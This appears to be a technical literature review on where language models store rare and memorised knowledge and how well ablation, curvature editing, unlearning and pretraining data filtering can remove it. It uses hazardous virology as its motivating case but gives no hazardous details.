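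Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that exact recall is entangled with general language modelling, and that the texts models memorise are "neither long-tail nor noisy". According to Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, they also found that most passages that seem memorised from a few copies either have near-copies in the training data or follow a template. In their account, certain words in the opening trigger a few influential later words, and the model's general ability fills in the rest.

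Dentan and colleagues tested whether recollection is a distinct process by training image-recognition networks to classify passages from the attention patterns of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. With four categories (recited, recollected, not memorised, and predictable from an obvious pattern), the networks did worst on recollected passages, with an F1 score of 64.7%. (F1 combines the share of correct identifications with the share of cases found.) They did much better with a simpler scheme of three categories, scoring at least 89% in each: passages the model had not memorised, those it could largely guess from the opening, and those it had to recall. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation from a few copies may be an illusion.

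That conclusion goes a little too far. Random guessing among four categories would score 25%, so the networks detected something distinctive about recollected passages. Their only input was attention patterns, while Eichin and colleagues found that a memorised passage's alignment with its own update came mostly from the MLP layers, so recollected passages could also differ from others in those layers. But many recollected passages are probably easy or near-duplicated text, which is stored mostly in shared capacity.

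Under Feldman's definition of memorisation, comparing a model with one trained without a particular passage would show whether the original model memorised it. If the model trained without the passage completes it nearly as well, the original has stored little about it. This test would take a lot of compute for a large model, although one pair of training runs could cover thousands of passages at once.

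Even passages that a model has truly memorised would be a poor sample of rare text, because most rare text is not memorised. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely recite strings repeated only a few times, and that the probability of recitation rises steadily with the number of copies. The opening paragraph of the paper on the Tarnby virus would most likely belong with the rare controls, which the model never learned to recite. The model could still have learned the year and the host from other texts, and the results for passages would then be weak evidence of where it stored those facts. Unusual passages, especially random strings, may also behave differently from ordinary prose.

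### Deleting the parameters behind recall

Eichin and colleagues also tried to remove the memorised passages from the model. They scored each parameter by how much it had helped lower the loss on these passages, summed over all 64 passages and the checkpoints up to a chosen step. They then set the highest-scoring parameters in the final model to zero. They excluded the embeddings because zeroing parameters there damaged the whole model along with its memories.

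With scores from the first 2,000 steps, deleting 0.02% of the eligible parameters left almost none of the passages extractable. With scores that included later steps, deleting 0.002%, or about 16,000 of some 800 million parameters, was enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity of up to about 10%.

The scores were pooled across passages, so a parameter that helped with many passages would rank above one that helped with a single passage. The procedure therefore favors parameters that many memories share, and the few it selected may not be where individual passages are stored. To look for dedicated parameters, a researcher would have to score each passage separately, delete its top parameters and check whether the model can still reproduce the other 63, much as Chang and colleagues did with neurons.

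The deleted parameters were also mostly in attention layers, although the passages' own updates had been most aligned with them in the MLP layers. Perhaps the ablation disabled the mechanism that retrieves passages but left much of their content in place. If so, a model that can no longer recite a passage might still hold information from it.

Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If a model still predicts each token correctly with 95% probability, it gets all 32 right only about 19% of the time. Eichin and colleagues could not extract 10% to 20% of the passages in an existing list of memorised text on their own system, apparently because of tiny numerical differences. Extractability can therefore fall to zero while the model still predicts most of the words correctly.

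In models with up to 1 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues could stop most recitation by disabling a single attention head. They found this head by testing those in the three attention layers where passages' updates were most aligned with one another. In Pythia-1B, zeroing the first head in the first layer left only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected ones extractable. Zeroing most other heads had little effect. Using the same search, they found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, where the function may be spread over several heads.

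This head must be shared, since recited and recollected passages both depend on it. It evidently has other functions too, because the loss on the control passages rose by about 0.25, an increase in perplexity of roughly 28%. It resembles the head that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo, and in both cases the contents of any one passage are presumably stored elsewhere. Disabling the head might help a developer stop a small model from reciting copyrighted text, but it would not remove virology while keeping everything else.

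### Weight directions that most text hardly uses

Rare material could have its own directions in a weight matrix even if it has no dedicated weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, searched for such directions by estimating the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. If the average curvature over many texts is low, changing the weights in that direction raises the loss only slightly on most of those texts.

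Calculating every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through a model and, for each MLP weight matrix *W*, recorded the vectors *a* that entered it and the gradients *g* of the loss at its output. From these they calculated two averages:

*A* = average of *aa*ᵀ

*G* = average of *gg*ᵀ

The eigenvectors *v*ⱼ of *A* are perpendicular patterns in the input, and the eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared strength of pattern *v*ⱼ. The eigenvectors *u*ᵢ of *G* are likewise perpendicular patterns in the output, and the eigenvalue λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along *u*ᵢ. The matrix *W* is a weighted sum of components *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, each of which turns input pattern *v*ⱼ into output pattern *u*ᵢ. The estimated curvature for each component is λᵢμⱼ.

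This product depends directly on how often an input pattern occurs. Suppose two patterns have the same strength when present, but one occurs at every token and the other at one token in 1,000. The second then has an eigenvalue μ 1,000 times smaller. A component used only for virology texts will therefore tend to have low curvature, even if it matters a great deal for those texts.

This seems to contradict earlier research, which found high curvature around memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues reconcile the two findings by distinguishing the curvature for one example from the average over many. If 1,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 1 along their own direction and zero along the others, the average over all the passages is 0.001 along each of those directions. A direction that all the passages share, with a curvature of 0.1 for each, has an average of 0.1, which is a hundred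 times larger, so it ranks higher.

To remove memories, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for memorised passages from the pretraining data, and from 99.9% to 16.1% for a separate set of famous quotations. The edit also made the model noticeably worse at predicting other text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

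They compared the curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to delete. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of passages similar to those on the list to 6%, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit needed examples of memorised text only to choose the layers, yet it worked better on a kind of text it had not been tuned for. Many different memorised passages therefore seem to depend on directions that the average text uses little.

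The edit also harmed other abilities, to very different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

The difference between the two kinds of factual question makes sense if the edit removed associations that few texts use. Answering from memory depends on one such association, the link between a particular subject and its answer. When the question comes with a source text, the model can instead find the answer in its prompt, a general skill that many texts call for.

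More surprisingly, the edit also impaired arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It may have lost individual sums that it had memorised, or precise machinery for calculation that most text never needs. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They found that arithmetic and trivia questions activated the deleted low-curvature directions more strongly, relative to the high-curvature ones, than ordinary text did. This suggests that these tasks use the deleted directions and did not fail only because they are easy to disrupt.

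The most direct evidence on rare knowledge comes from a test of 26 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city. After the curvature edit, accuracy hardly changed on the most common kinds but dropped by 78% on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. The frequency ranking is rough because it uses an indirect measure and comes from an earlier model with different training data. Weak storage could also explain part of the drop, as in the ablations of relation neurons. A useful control would be to delete random components until accuracy on common facts falls as much as it did after the edit, then check whether accuracy on rare facts falls less.

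Low-curvature directions are the closest match researchers have found in ordinary models to the quiet parameters of the isolation argument. But memorised passages and other text both used low- and high-curvature directions, only to different degrees. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, and the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

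These quiet directions cover many subjects, so deleting them all to remove virology would also remove knowledge of chief executives and the ability to do arithmetic. Each subject might have its own directions within the set, as the averaging argument assumes for individual passages. If so, a developer could delete only those for virology. The edit removed the whole set, so it did not test whether a smaller deletion would spare the other subjects.

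## Rare text compared with unusual text

Experiments on removing memorised text often use random strings, because a model can reproduce such a string only by having memorised it. The results may not apply to rare text in general, because random strings stand out mainly for resembling no other text, and a text can be rare without being unusual in this way.

How often a model sees a text is a simple count. One way to measure how unusual a text is comes from Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*. They define the difficulty of a text *x* as its expected loss under a model that never trained on it:

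difficulty(*x*) = E[−log *f*(*x*; θ₋)]

Here θ₋ is the parameters of a model trained without *x*, *f* is the probability that this model gives the text, and E is the average over training runs. A text is unusual if its difficulty is high for its length. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Ordinary text | Unusual text |
|---|---|---|
| Seen many times | A common software licence notice | A random string repeated on many web pages |
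| Seen once | An ordinary short story | A unique identifier, such as one customer's order number |

Frequent random strings also exist outside experiments. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model perfectly reproduced one, a 64-character code that web pages use to check that a downloaded file is genuine. Many of the recollected passages that Eichin and colleagues studied are easy to complete, so they probably belong with the short story.

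A virology review is fairly rare text, but it is written in ordinary scientific English. A laboratory protocol is harder to classify because it can mix ordinary instructions, such as incubating cells for an hour, with catalogue numbers or short DNA sequences that are close to random. Protocols also vary in frequency. A supplier's standard instructions may appear on hundreds of pages, and one laboratory's variant only once.

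### Repeated stories and random strings

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared ordinary and unusual text directly in *Memorization Sinks*. Most of the paper is about a training method that reserves neurons for memorised text, but they began with standard training. They trained a transformer with 344 million parameters on about 16 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version of the data, 100 stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, they attached a string of random tokens to each of 100 stories and repeated each combined text 128 times. Both versions also contained 20,000 stories that appeared once.

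To find the neurons responsible for the repeated text, they used two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had compared: pruning and integrated gradients, the attribution method that Dai and colleagues had applied to facts. They then switched off a growing share of the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text and on new stories.

Integrated gradients removed the text with random strings very well, raising the model's loss on that text with little effect on new stories. It was less effective at removing the ordinary stories and did more damage to the model. Pruning worked poorly on both kinds of text, but it also did more damage when the target was the ordinary stories. The model's loss on new stories was falling while it memorised the ordinary ones, so there was no phase of training in which it only memorised.

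Part of this contrast comes from how Ghosal and colleagues measured forgetting. A model that has never seen a story can still predict much of it, but it can predict a random string no better than chance. Complete forgetting therefore raises the loss much more for the string, which makes the string look easier to remove. The damage to new stories is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how far the loss on the target can rise. It suggests that the neurons behind a memorised story also help the model predict other stories. The neurons behind the random strings may have other uses too, but testing only on new stories could not detect damage to other abilities, such as the model's memory of other strings.

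### Why training might reuse general features

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a theorem that may explain the result. It concerns a much simpler network, with two linear layers that together act as one matrix *W*. The network trains on many examples that appear once and one that appears repeatedly. Each input consists of general features, which the examples share, and private features. The repeated example's private features are perpendicular to those of all the others, so they effectively act as its tag. The network could memorise the example through this tag or by changing how it processes the general features.

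The proof compares the size of the two solutions, measured by ‖*W*‖², the sum of the squared entries of *W*.

1. Let *W*\* be the smallest matrix that fits all the examples that appear once. It uses only general features, which it combines in *r* separate components.
2. On the repeated example, the output of *W*\* misses the target by some amount Δ.
3. If the network corrects this through the tag alone, ‖*W*‖² grows by ‖Δ‖².
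4. If it spreads the correction over the *r* existing components and one new one, ‖*W*‖² grows by at most 2‖Δ‖²/*r*. This is less than ‖Δ‖² whenever *r* is greater than 2.
5. Varre and colleagues (2023) had proved that gradient descent with extremely small steps, from suitable starting values, ends at the smallest matrix that fits all the data.
6. The solution that uses only the tag is not the smallest, so training does not end there.

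Spreading the correction across several weights makes it smaller, because its size is measured by the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a story activates ten general features and its own tag, each with strength 1, and the output has to rise by 1. Changing only the tag's weight by 1 adds 1 to the sum. Changing all eleven weights by 1/11 has the same effect on the output but adds only 11 × (1/11)², or about 0.09. However, ten of those eleven weights also affect other stories. To delete the memory, a developer would have to change them back without knowing their earlier values.

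The proof assumes that the network can spread the correction in this way and still fit every other example exactly. It also requires *W*\* to be small, the loss to be the squared error, and the network to have no non-linear step between its layers. A transformer meets neither of the last two conditions. The proof rules out a memory that uses the tag alone, but it doesn't show how much of the memory ends up in the general features.

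The theorem also does not cover random strings. By the same reasoning, spreading the correction would help little with a string that activates few general features. This would fit the experiment, but Ghosal and colleagues do not prove it.

### What equal repetition leaves untested

Every repeated text in the experiment appeared 128 times, so the results isolate the effect of unusualness and don't test rarity. The repeated stories were also common as a group, making up 12,800 of the 32,800 documents the model saw (39%). The theorem doesn't show the effect of rarity on language models either, because it describes a network that trains until it fits everything perfectly. The smallest matrix that does so is the same whether the memorised example appears once or 128 times. Language models stop far short of a perfect fit, so frequency may well matter for them.

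To test the effect of rarity, a researcher would vary the number of copies while keeping the kind of text the same. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) divides book excerpts into 12 groups that appear between 1 and 128 times in training, balanced by how well another model predicted the excerpts beforehand. The study uses these groups to compare how two pretraining formats affect memorisation, but a researcher could also use them to test whether excerpts with fewer copies are easier to remove.

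### Varying both factors

Baluta and colleagues had already varied both factors in 2024, though in a small translation model with 220 million parameters. They added random ten-character strings and ordinary sentence pairs to 4.6 million English-German sentence pairs. Each kind of addition had three sets of 512 items, which the model saw once, ten times and 100 times, respectively. They then tried to make the model unlearn one set at a time by gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to make the chosen text less likely. After each of 16 steps, they measured how well the model translated new sentences.

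The random strings took longer to unlearn than the ordinary sentences, but unlearning them did less harm. After all 16 steps, the model still assigned them noticeably higher probability than random strings it had never seen, and its translations were almost as good as before. The ordinary sentences became unlikely much sooner, and translation quality fell rapidly. The two kinds of text had been repeated equally often, so frequency does not explain the difference. Stopping earlier would have avoided some of the harm, because the unlearning overshot and made the ordinary sentences less likely than they would be under a model that had never trained on them.

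Baluta and colleagues attribute the harm to an effect on similar text. When they made the model unlearn one set of ordinary sentences, it also partly forgot similar sentences from its training data, but its performance on similar sentences outside that data hardly changed. Among the ordinary sentences, the more difficult ones had a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality, so the harm seems to depend on how unusual the text is.

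No later removal experiment seems to have varied both factors in this way, but several studies have done so for memorisation. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts inserted passages from recent web pages into the training of Pythia models, along with copies in which the tokens were shuffled. After one exposure, in a batch of 128 texts, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. The models usually recited more of the ordinary passages after repeated exposure too. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) similarly found that models memorise complex sequences less often than simple ones unless they see them repeatedly.

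An unusual text that a model has memorised therefore probably appeared many times in its training data. This may be why there is little evidence about removing text that is both rare and unusual, since a model has often memorised too little of it to test.

Huang, Yang and Potts also found signs of entanglement at a much lower rate of repetition than in the TinyStories experiment. They compared a model that had seen each inserted passage once per 10,000 examples with an otherwise similar model that had not seen the passages. The second model still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the first had memorised. For the rest, the researchers copied internal states from the first model into the second. In most layers, over half of the copied states that produced the next memorised token still did so when the second model's own weights performed that layer's computation. Recall therefore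 relied heavily on weights that had never been trained on the passage. Because the analysis pooled ordinary and shuffled passages, it doesn't show whether recall of ordinary ones relied more on these weights.

### Similar text and damage from removal

Unlearning text that makes up a small share of the training data still seems to damage a model's handling of similar text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages and invented biographies into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. The insertions made up 0.016% of its 500 billion tokens, and even the most repeated texts, with 256 copies each, appeared only about once every 2 billion tokens. When the researchers tried to unlearn half of these texts, all three methods they tested also weakened the model's memory of the other half and its predictions on similar texts it had never seen. Each biography contained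 a random identifier among its ordinary details, but they did not try to unlearn random strings on their own, so the test can't show how much of the damage was due to the texts being ordinary.

Similarity matters because of gradient alignment, which also determines whether other text erodes a memorised passage. A developer may want to remove some text (the forget set) from a model while keeping its performance on other text (the retain set). If the dot product of the two sets' gradients is positive, a small step along the forget set's gradient also raises the loss on the retain set. The developer can choose a better step, but Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Hard Can It Be?* that even the best small step gives a worse trade-off between forgetting and retaining as the dot product grows, if the gradients' lengths stay the same.

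They tested this on a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The forget set ranged from a whole category of images, such as all the ships, to a random selection from every category. The dot product rose with the share of randomly selected images (a correlation of 0.99), and unlearning became harder for all the methods tested. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the dot product was about 50% larger when the retain set contained paraphrases of the text to remove. Chen and colleagues did not vary how often the model had seen the text.

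The experiment with photographs suggests that removing all of virology might be easier than removing only its hazardous parts. If only the hazardous parts were removed, the retain set would contain many papers that closely resemble the removed ones. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found a related problem in fine-tuned models: similar examples in the training data generally prevented unlearning from fully removing a target's influence. So deleting one paper on the Tarnby virus may achieve little if the model has also learned from a dozen others like it.

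These studies change the data to make the two sets more similar, which could also affect unlearning in other ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed and varying how entangled the two domains are inside the model. More entanglement led to more damage, which supports Ghosal and colleagues' explanation for their results.

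One theoretical result points the other way. According to *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026), Allouah and colleagues (2025) showed that removing unusual data can sometimes be harder than retraining the model from scratch. Their result concerns procedures with a mathematical guarantee of removal, which usually requires a much simpler loss function than a neural network has. It also concerns a different kind of difficulty, since completely erasing a random string may take many steps, as in the translation model, yet do little harm to other text.

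### Where hazardous text falls

Hazardous text is rare, but most of it is probably ordinary scientific prose. If so, experiments with random strings make its removal look easier than it is. The experiments with repeated stories are a better guide, and they suggest that switching off the responsible neurons would remove the text only partly and would damage similar text, such as other biology and medicine. The damage might also spread to other sciences. In one experiment, *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trained a small model to forget everything except medicine. The material it failed to forget included a school science question about nuclear fusion, so the model may handle much of science in similar ways.

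Nobody seems to have measured how ordinary hazardous text is, but the definition of difficulty provides a way to do so. A researcher could take a model trained on filtered data, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and compare its loss on the removed documents with its loss on other biology papers. A small difference would mean that the removed documents are ordinary for biology papers. Measuring the loss token by token would also show whether it is concentrated in a few details.

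Those details may be easier to remove than the prose around them. The TinyStories experiment attached random strings to ordinary stories, much as a protocol might include a catalogue number or a DNA sequence. But many important details are common words that are merely hard to predict. For example, the name "Tarnby virus" doesn't suggest a bank vole, but a model that has learned the connection probably represents the vole with the same features it uses in every other text about voles.

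## How much of a rare domain is learned from other text

A model can learn the grammar, statistics and general biology in a virology paper from other text, but it can learn the date the Tarnby virus was isolated only from text that mentions the virus. To measure the shared part, researchers can train a second model on the same data with the domain filtered out. The second model's ability in the domain comes from other text. Its performance shows roughly how well a model should still perform in the domain after a perfect removal, but it doesn't show where an unfiltered model stores the shared part.

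### Filtered models and compute ratios

Roland and colleagues trained filtered models as a standard against which to judge their separate modules. They compared each one with a baseline trained on all the data, using the compute ratio, which is the fraction of the baseline's training at which the baseline reached the same loss. To calculate it, they fitted a curve to the baseline's loss on a domain after *s* training steps:

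*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^−α

Here *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants. The paper divides the step at which this curve reaches the filtered model's loss by the step at which it reaches the baseline's final loss.

A large difference in compute can correspond to a small difference in loss, because loss falls quickly at first and slowly later. If α were 0.1 and *s*₀ negligible, a ratio of 0.5 would mean a loss only 7% higher than the baseline's, and a ratio of 0.1 would mean one 26% higher. A ratio of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the filtered model has half the baseline's knowledge. It means that the filtered model, trained on none of the domain's text, predicts the domain as well as the baseline does halfway through training, when the baseline has trained on half of that text.

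One set of experiments used two million simple children's stories on 48 topics. A model with 26 million parameters, trained without four of the topics, still reached compute ratios of 0.64 on stories about deadlines, 0.69 on aliens, 0.84 on cultural traditions and 0.90 on bygone eras. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The baseline continued with a spaceship landing in the yard, while the filtered model wrote the right kind of children's story but without aliens, using a broomstick and a talking robot instead.

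### Four domains with equal shares

The experiments with real text covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each made up 0.25% of the training data, so any differences between them must come from something other than rarity.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and then added a small set of weights trained on virology. The model never trained on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp, so its performance on them shows what it learned from other text. Its compute ratio was 0.72 on cybersecurity, 0.60 on nuclear physics and only 0.10 on Lisp. Virology has no separate figure, but we can estimate one from the published averages. Separately trained filtered models averaged 0.53 over all the removed domains, and 0.49 when virology was the domain they kept. If a domain's ratio does not depend much on which other domain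 the model keeps, the ratio for virology must have been about 0.65.

Lisp differs from the other three domains in two ways. Its syntax is unlike that of most programming languages, so other code may not help much in learning it. The researchers also removed Lisp from the general code, whereas they labelled virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics by the source of each document. Any web pages about viruses therefore stayed in the general text, which was mostly educational web pages. The ratio of 0.65 for virology probably reflects a good deal of virology that the filtered model learned from the web, as well as general skills. The ratio would probably have been lower if the researchers had filtered the web pages too.

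### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These filtered models kept virology and left out the other three domains. Their compute ratios fell steadily on the removed domains but stayed close to 1 elsewhere:

| Parameters | General text | Virology (kept) | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
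| 200 million | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.42 |

The two largest sizes had only one training run each. Some of the small shortfall on general text probably comes from how the training text was grouped rather than from filtering. Most of the filtered models trained on one kind of text per update, while the baselines mixed several. A 200-million-parameter model trained on all the data, but with one kind of text per update, also had a ratio of only 0.95 on general text.

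Roland and colleagues conjecture that in a small model, most of the improvement on any domain comes from general language structure, which the filtered model can learn just as well from other text. As models and datasets grow, more of the baseline's improvement would come from domain-specific material, which would explain why the ratio falls on the removed domains. This conjecture fits the threshold Gu and colleagues found, since larger models store rarer facts, which a filtered model has no opportunity to learn.

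The experiment does not isolate the effect of model size, however, because the larger models were also trained on more data. The smallest baseline was trained on about 2.4 million tokens of each rare domain and the largest on about 250 million. Part of the fall could also come from the measure itself, because a constant difference in loss produces a lower compute ratio as the baseline improves. For example, if the filtered model's loss is always 0.1 higher than the baseline's and α is 0.1, the ratio is 0.72 when the baseline's final loss is 3 but 0.61 when it is 2.

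The average over the removed domains could also hide different trends, but Lisp alone cannot explain the fall beyond 800 million parameters. Its ratio was already about 0.1 at that size, so Lisp could account for at most about half of the further 0.2 fall in the sum of the three ratios. The rest must have come from cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models still do better on the removed domains than smaller ones in absolute terms. Their general knowledge improves with size, but the ratio falls because the baseline improves faster. A developer who filters out a domain therefore cannot assume that performance on it will stay fixed as the model grows.

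Larger filtered models also remained further behind their baselines after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. The smallest filtered model matched its baseline, but the largest reached a ratio of only 0.45. Half a million tokens was about a fifth of the smallest baseline's training data from each domain, but only 0.2% of the largest baseline's.

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from educational web text, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale. When they removed whole medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. When they instead replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, the fraction was about 1/7,000.

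These figures are much lower than the ratios for cybersecurity or nuclear physics, but they are not directly comparable. Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with smaller unfiltered models instead of with earlier points in a single run, and medicine probably makes up far more than 0.25% of educational web text. The large difference between their two filters is more informative, because it suggests that models learn a lot of medicine from passages in documents mainly about something else. However, the difference exaggerates this effect, because a model that is never trained to produce medical words gives them very low probabilities.

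Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a capability from the few examples that a filter misses.

### Which words a filtered model gets wrong

The compute ratio can be high even when a filtered model has lost nearly all the facts that matter. If the filtered model gives the correct word about a third of the probability that the baseline does on one token in 20, and the two are equal on every other token, its average loss is only about 0.05 higher. With a baseline loss of 2.5 and α at 0.1, the compute ratio would still be about 0.8.

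When a model lacks a domain, the extra loss seems to fall on a small number of words. Roland and colleagues took one sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and colored every token by how much its loss rose when the model lacked the domain. In a sentence about how herpes simplex virus lies dormant, the loss rose most on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". In the other two sentences, it rose on words such as "attack", "misclassify" and "fission". The loss on grammatical words and general vocabulary hardly changed. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations and gave each its own color scale, so the examples do not show what fraction of a typical paper depends on the domain.

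Several of the affected words, such as "expression" and "attack", appear in all kinds of text. The filtered model must therefore have learned them, but it does not predict them at these points. Much of the domain-specific knowledge thus seems to consist of connections between common words.

Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern when they asked filtered models about health. Some answers were mostly coherent but false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Others were repetitive, such as one about bone cysts that kept returning to the word "bacteria". An AI judge rated the largest token-filtered model's answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and coherent and relevant about a quarter as often, so the model had lost more than facts. On multiple-choice medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Their performance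 fell slightly on biology and not noticeably on subjects further from medicine.

Filtered models can still represent the domain as a whole. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to distinguish medical tokens from others, and it worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. It was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models mainly separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, finding a direction for "medicine" in a model is poor evidence that the model has detailed medical knowledge.

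### Filtering hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge closer to what developers want to remove. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text related to biological weapons, then tested them with questions on topics such as dual-use virology, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The multiple-choice prompts included all four answers. The cloze prompts included only the question, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately. Chance is 25% in both versions. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

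| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models kept over half of the baseline's advantage over chance on the multiple-choice questions and almost none of it on the cloze questions. Guessing strategies probably explain much of this difference. On the full set of questions, choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but a model may still be able to rule out some answers using general biology. Other text therefore taught the filtered models how to choose between plausible answers, but apparently not the facts.

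This is compatible with the much higher compute ratio for virology. Loss is averaged over every word of a paper, and a model can predict most of those words from general knowledge, whereas the cloze questions test only specific facts. The filter was also broader, covering web pages as well as papers.

Filtered models could still use the missing facts when given them. They did well on a new set of questions when the prompt included the abstract of a paper containing the answer, so they had evidently learned from other text how to read a biology abstract and find an answer in it. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not raise their scores on the hazardous topics, which suggests that the knowledge was absent, not just hidden. The models also resisted relearning during training on up to 300 million tokens of closely related papers.

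The filters removed a lot of harmless text along with the target. Many ordinary biology papers matched the keyword list, and the version with a classifier also removed a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The filtered models therefore lacked some related text that might have helped them with hazardous topics, so their low scores could understate how much a model can learn about these topics from the rest of biology.

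In the final stage of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%. Scores on the hazardous topics were nearly the same with both filters, so the text that the classifier restored seems to have contributed little to those scores. A more precise filter might restore more relevant text and give a different result.

### Experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models

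Mixture-of-experts models might seem well suited to storing a domain separately. They replace the MLP in each layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router in the layer chooses a few experts to process each token. Capacity here means whole experts. If the router sent one expert all the virology text and little else, a developer could delete that expert.

A rare domain is unlikely to take up a whole expert, because training usually includes a penalty for using experts unevenly. Typical models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer. Even with 128 experts and only one chosen for each token, each expert would process about 0.8% of all tokens. A domain that made up 0.25% of the text would supply less than a third of one expert's tokens, and the rest would have to come from other subjects.

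The experts that researchers have examined each cover many unrelated subjects. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. Each expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, whereas they would all fall into one group if each expert covered a single subject. Random assignment would give about 16.6 groups, so the experts had some thematic coherence.

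Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the sharing argument also applies to experts, because unrelated features seldom occur together and so interfere less when they share one. Second, training penalizes uneven use of experts, so if a batch contains text on only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. This second argument seems weak for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens must cover many subjects, unless the penalty applies to smaller parts of each batch. The measurements come from one late layer of each model and may miss rare features, which sparse autoencoders often fail to recover.

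Specialization may be clearer in individual neurons than in whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found neurons associated with only one of the domains it compared, within experts that also served other domains. Some experts contained a disproportionate number of one domain's neurons. But the paper compared only a handful of broad domains, and a neuron exclusive to one of them may still serve many narrower domains.

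A few experts come close to covering a single narrow subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes most experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as handling a particular grammatical construction, but it also reports one in OLMoE associated with patent and legal citations. Such citations have a very distinctive format, so this expert may have specialized in the format instead of the subject. Ordinary virology prose has no such obvious cue for the router to use.

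Other studies compare kinds of grammatical test or languages, which are even less like rare domains. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that the router tended to select different experts for different kinds of grammatical test, but no expert was exclusive to one kind. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) classifies experts by whether one language dominates their use or several share them. Languages are unlike rare domains because two languages differ in almost every word, while a virology paper in English shares most of its words with other English text.

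No one seems to have published a measurement of how an ordinary router distributes tokens from a domain as small as virology. Even if a router sent most virology tokens to the same few experts, those experts might contribute only grammatical knowledge.

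## Whether rarely seen knowledge is easier to unlearn

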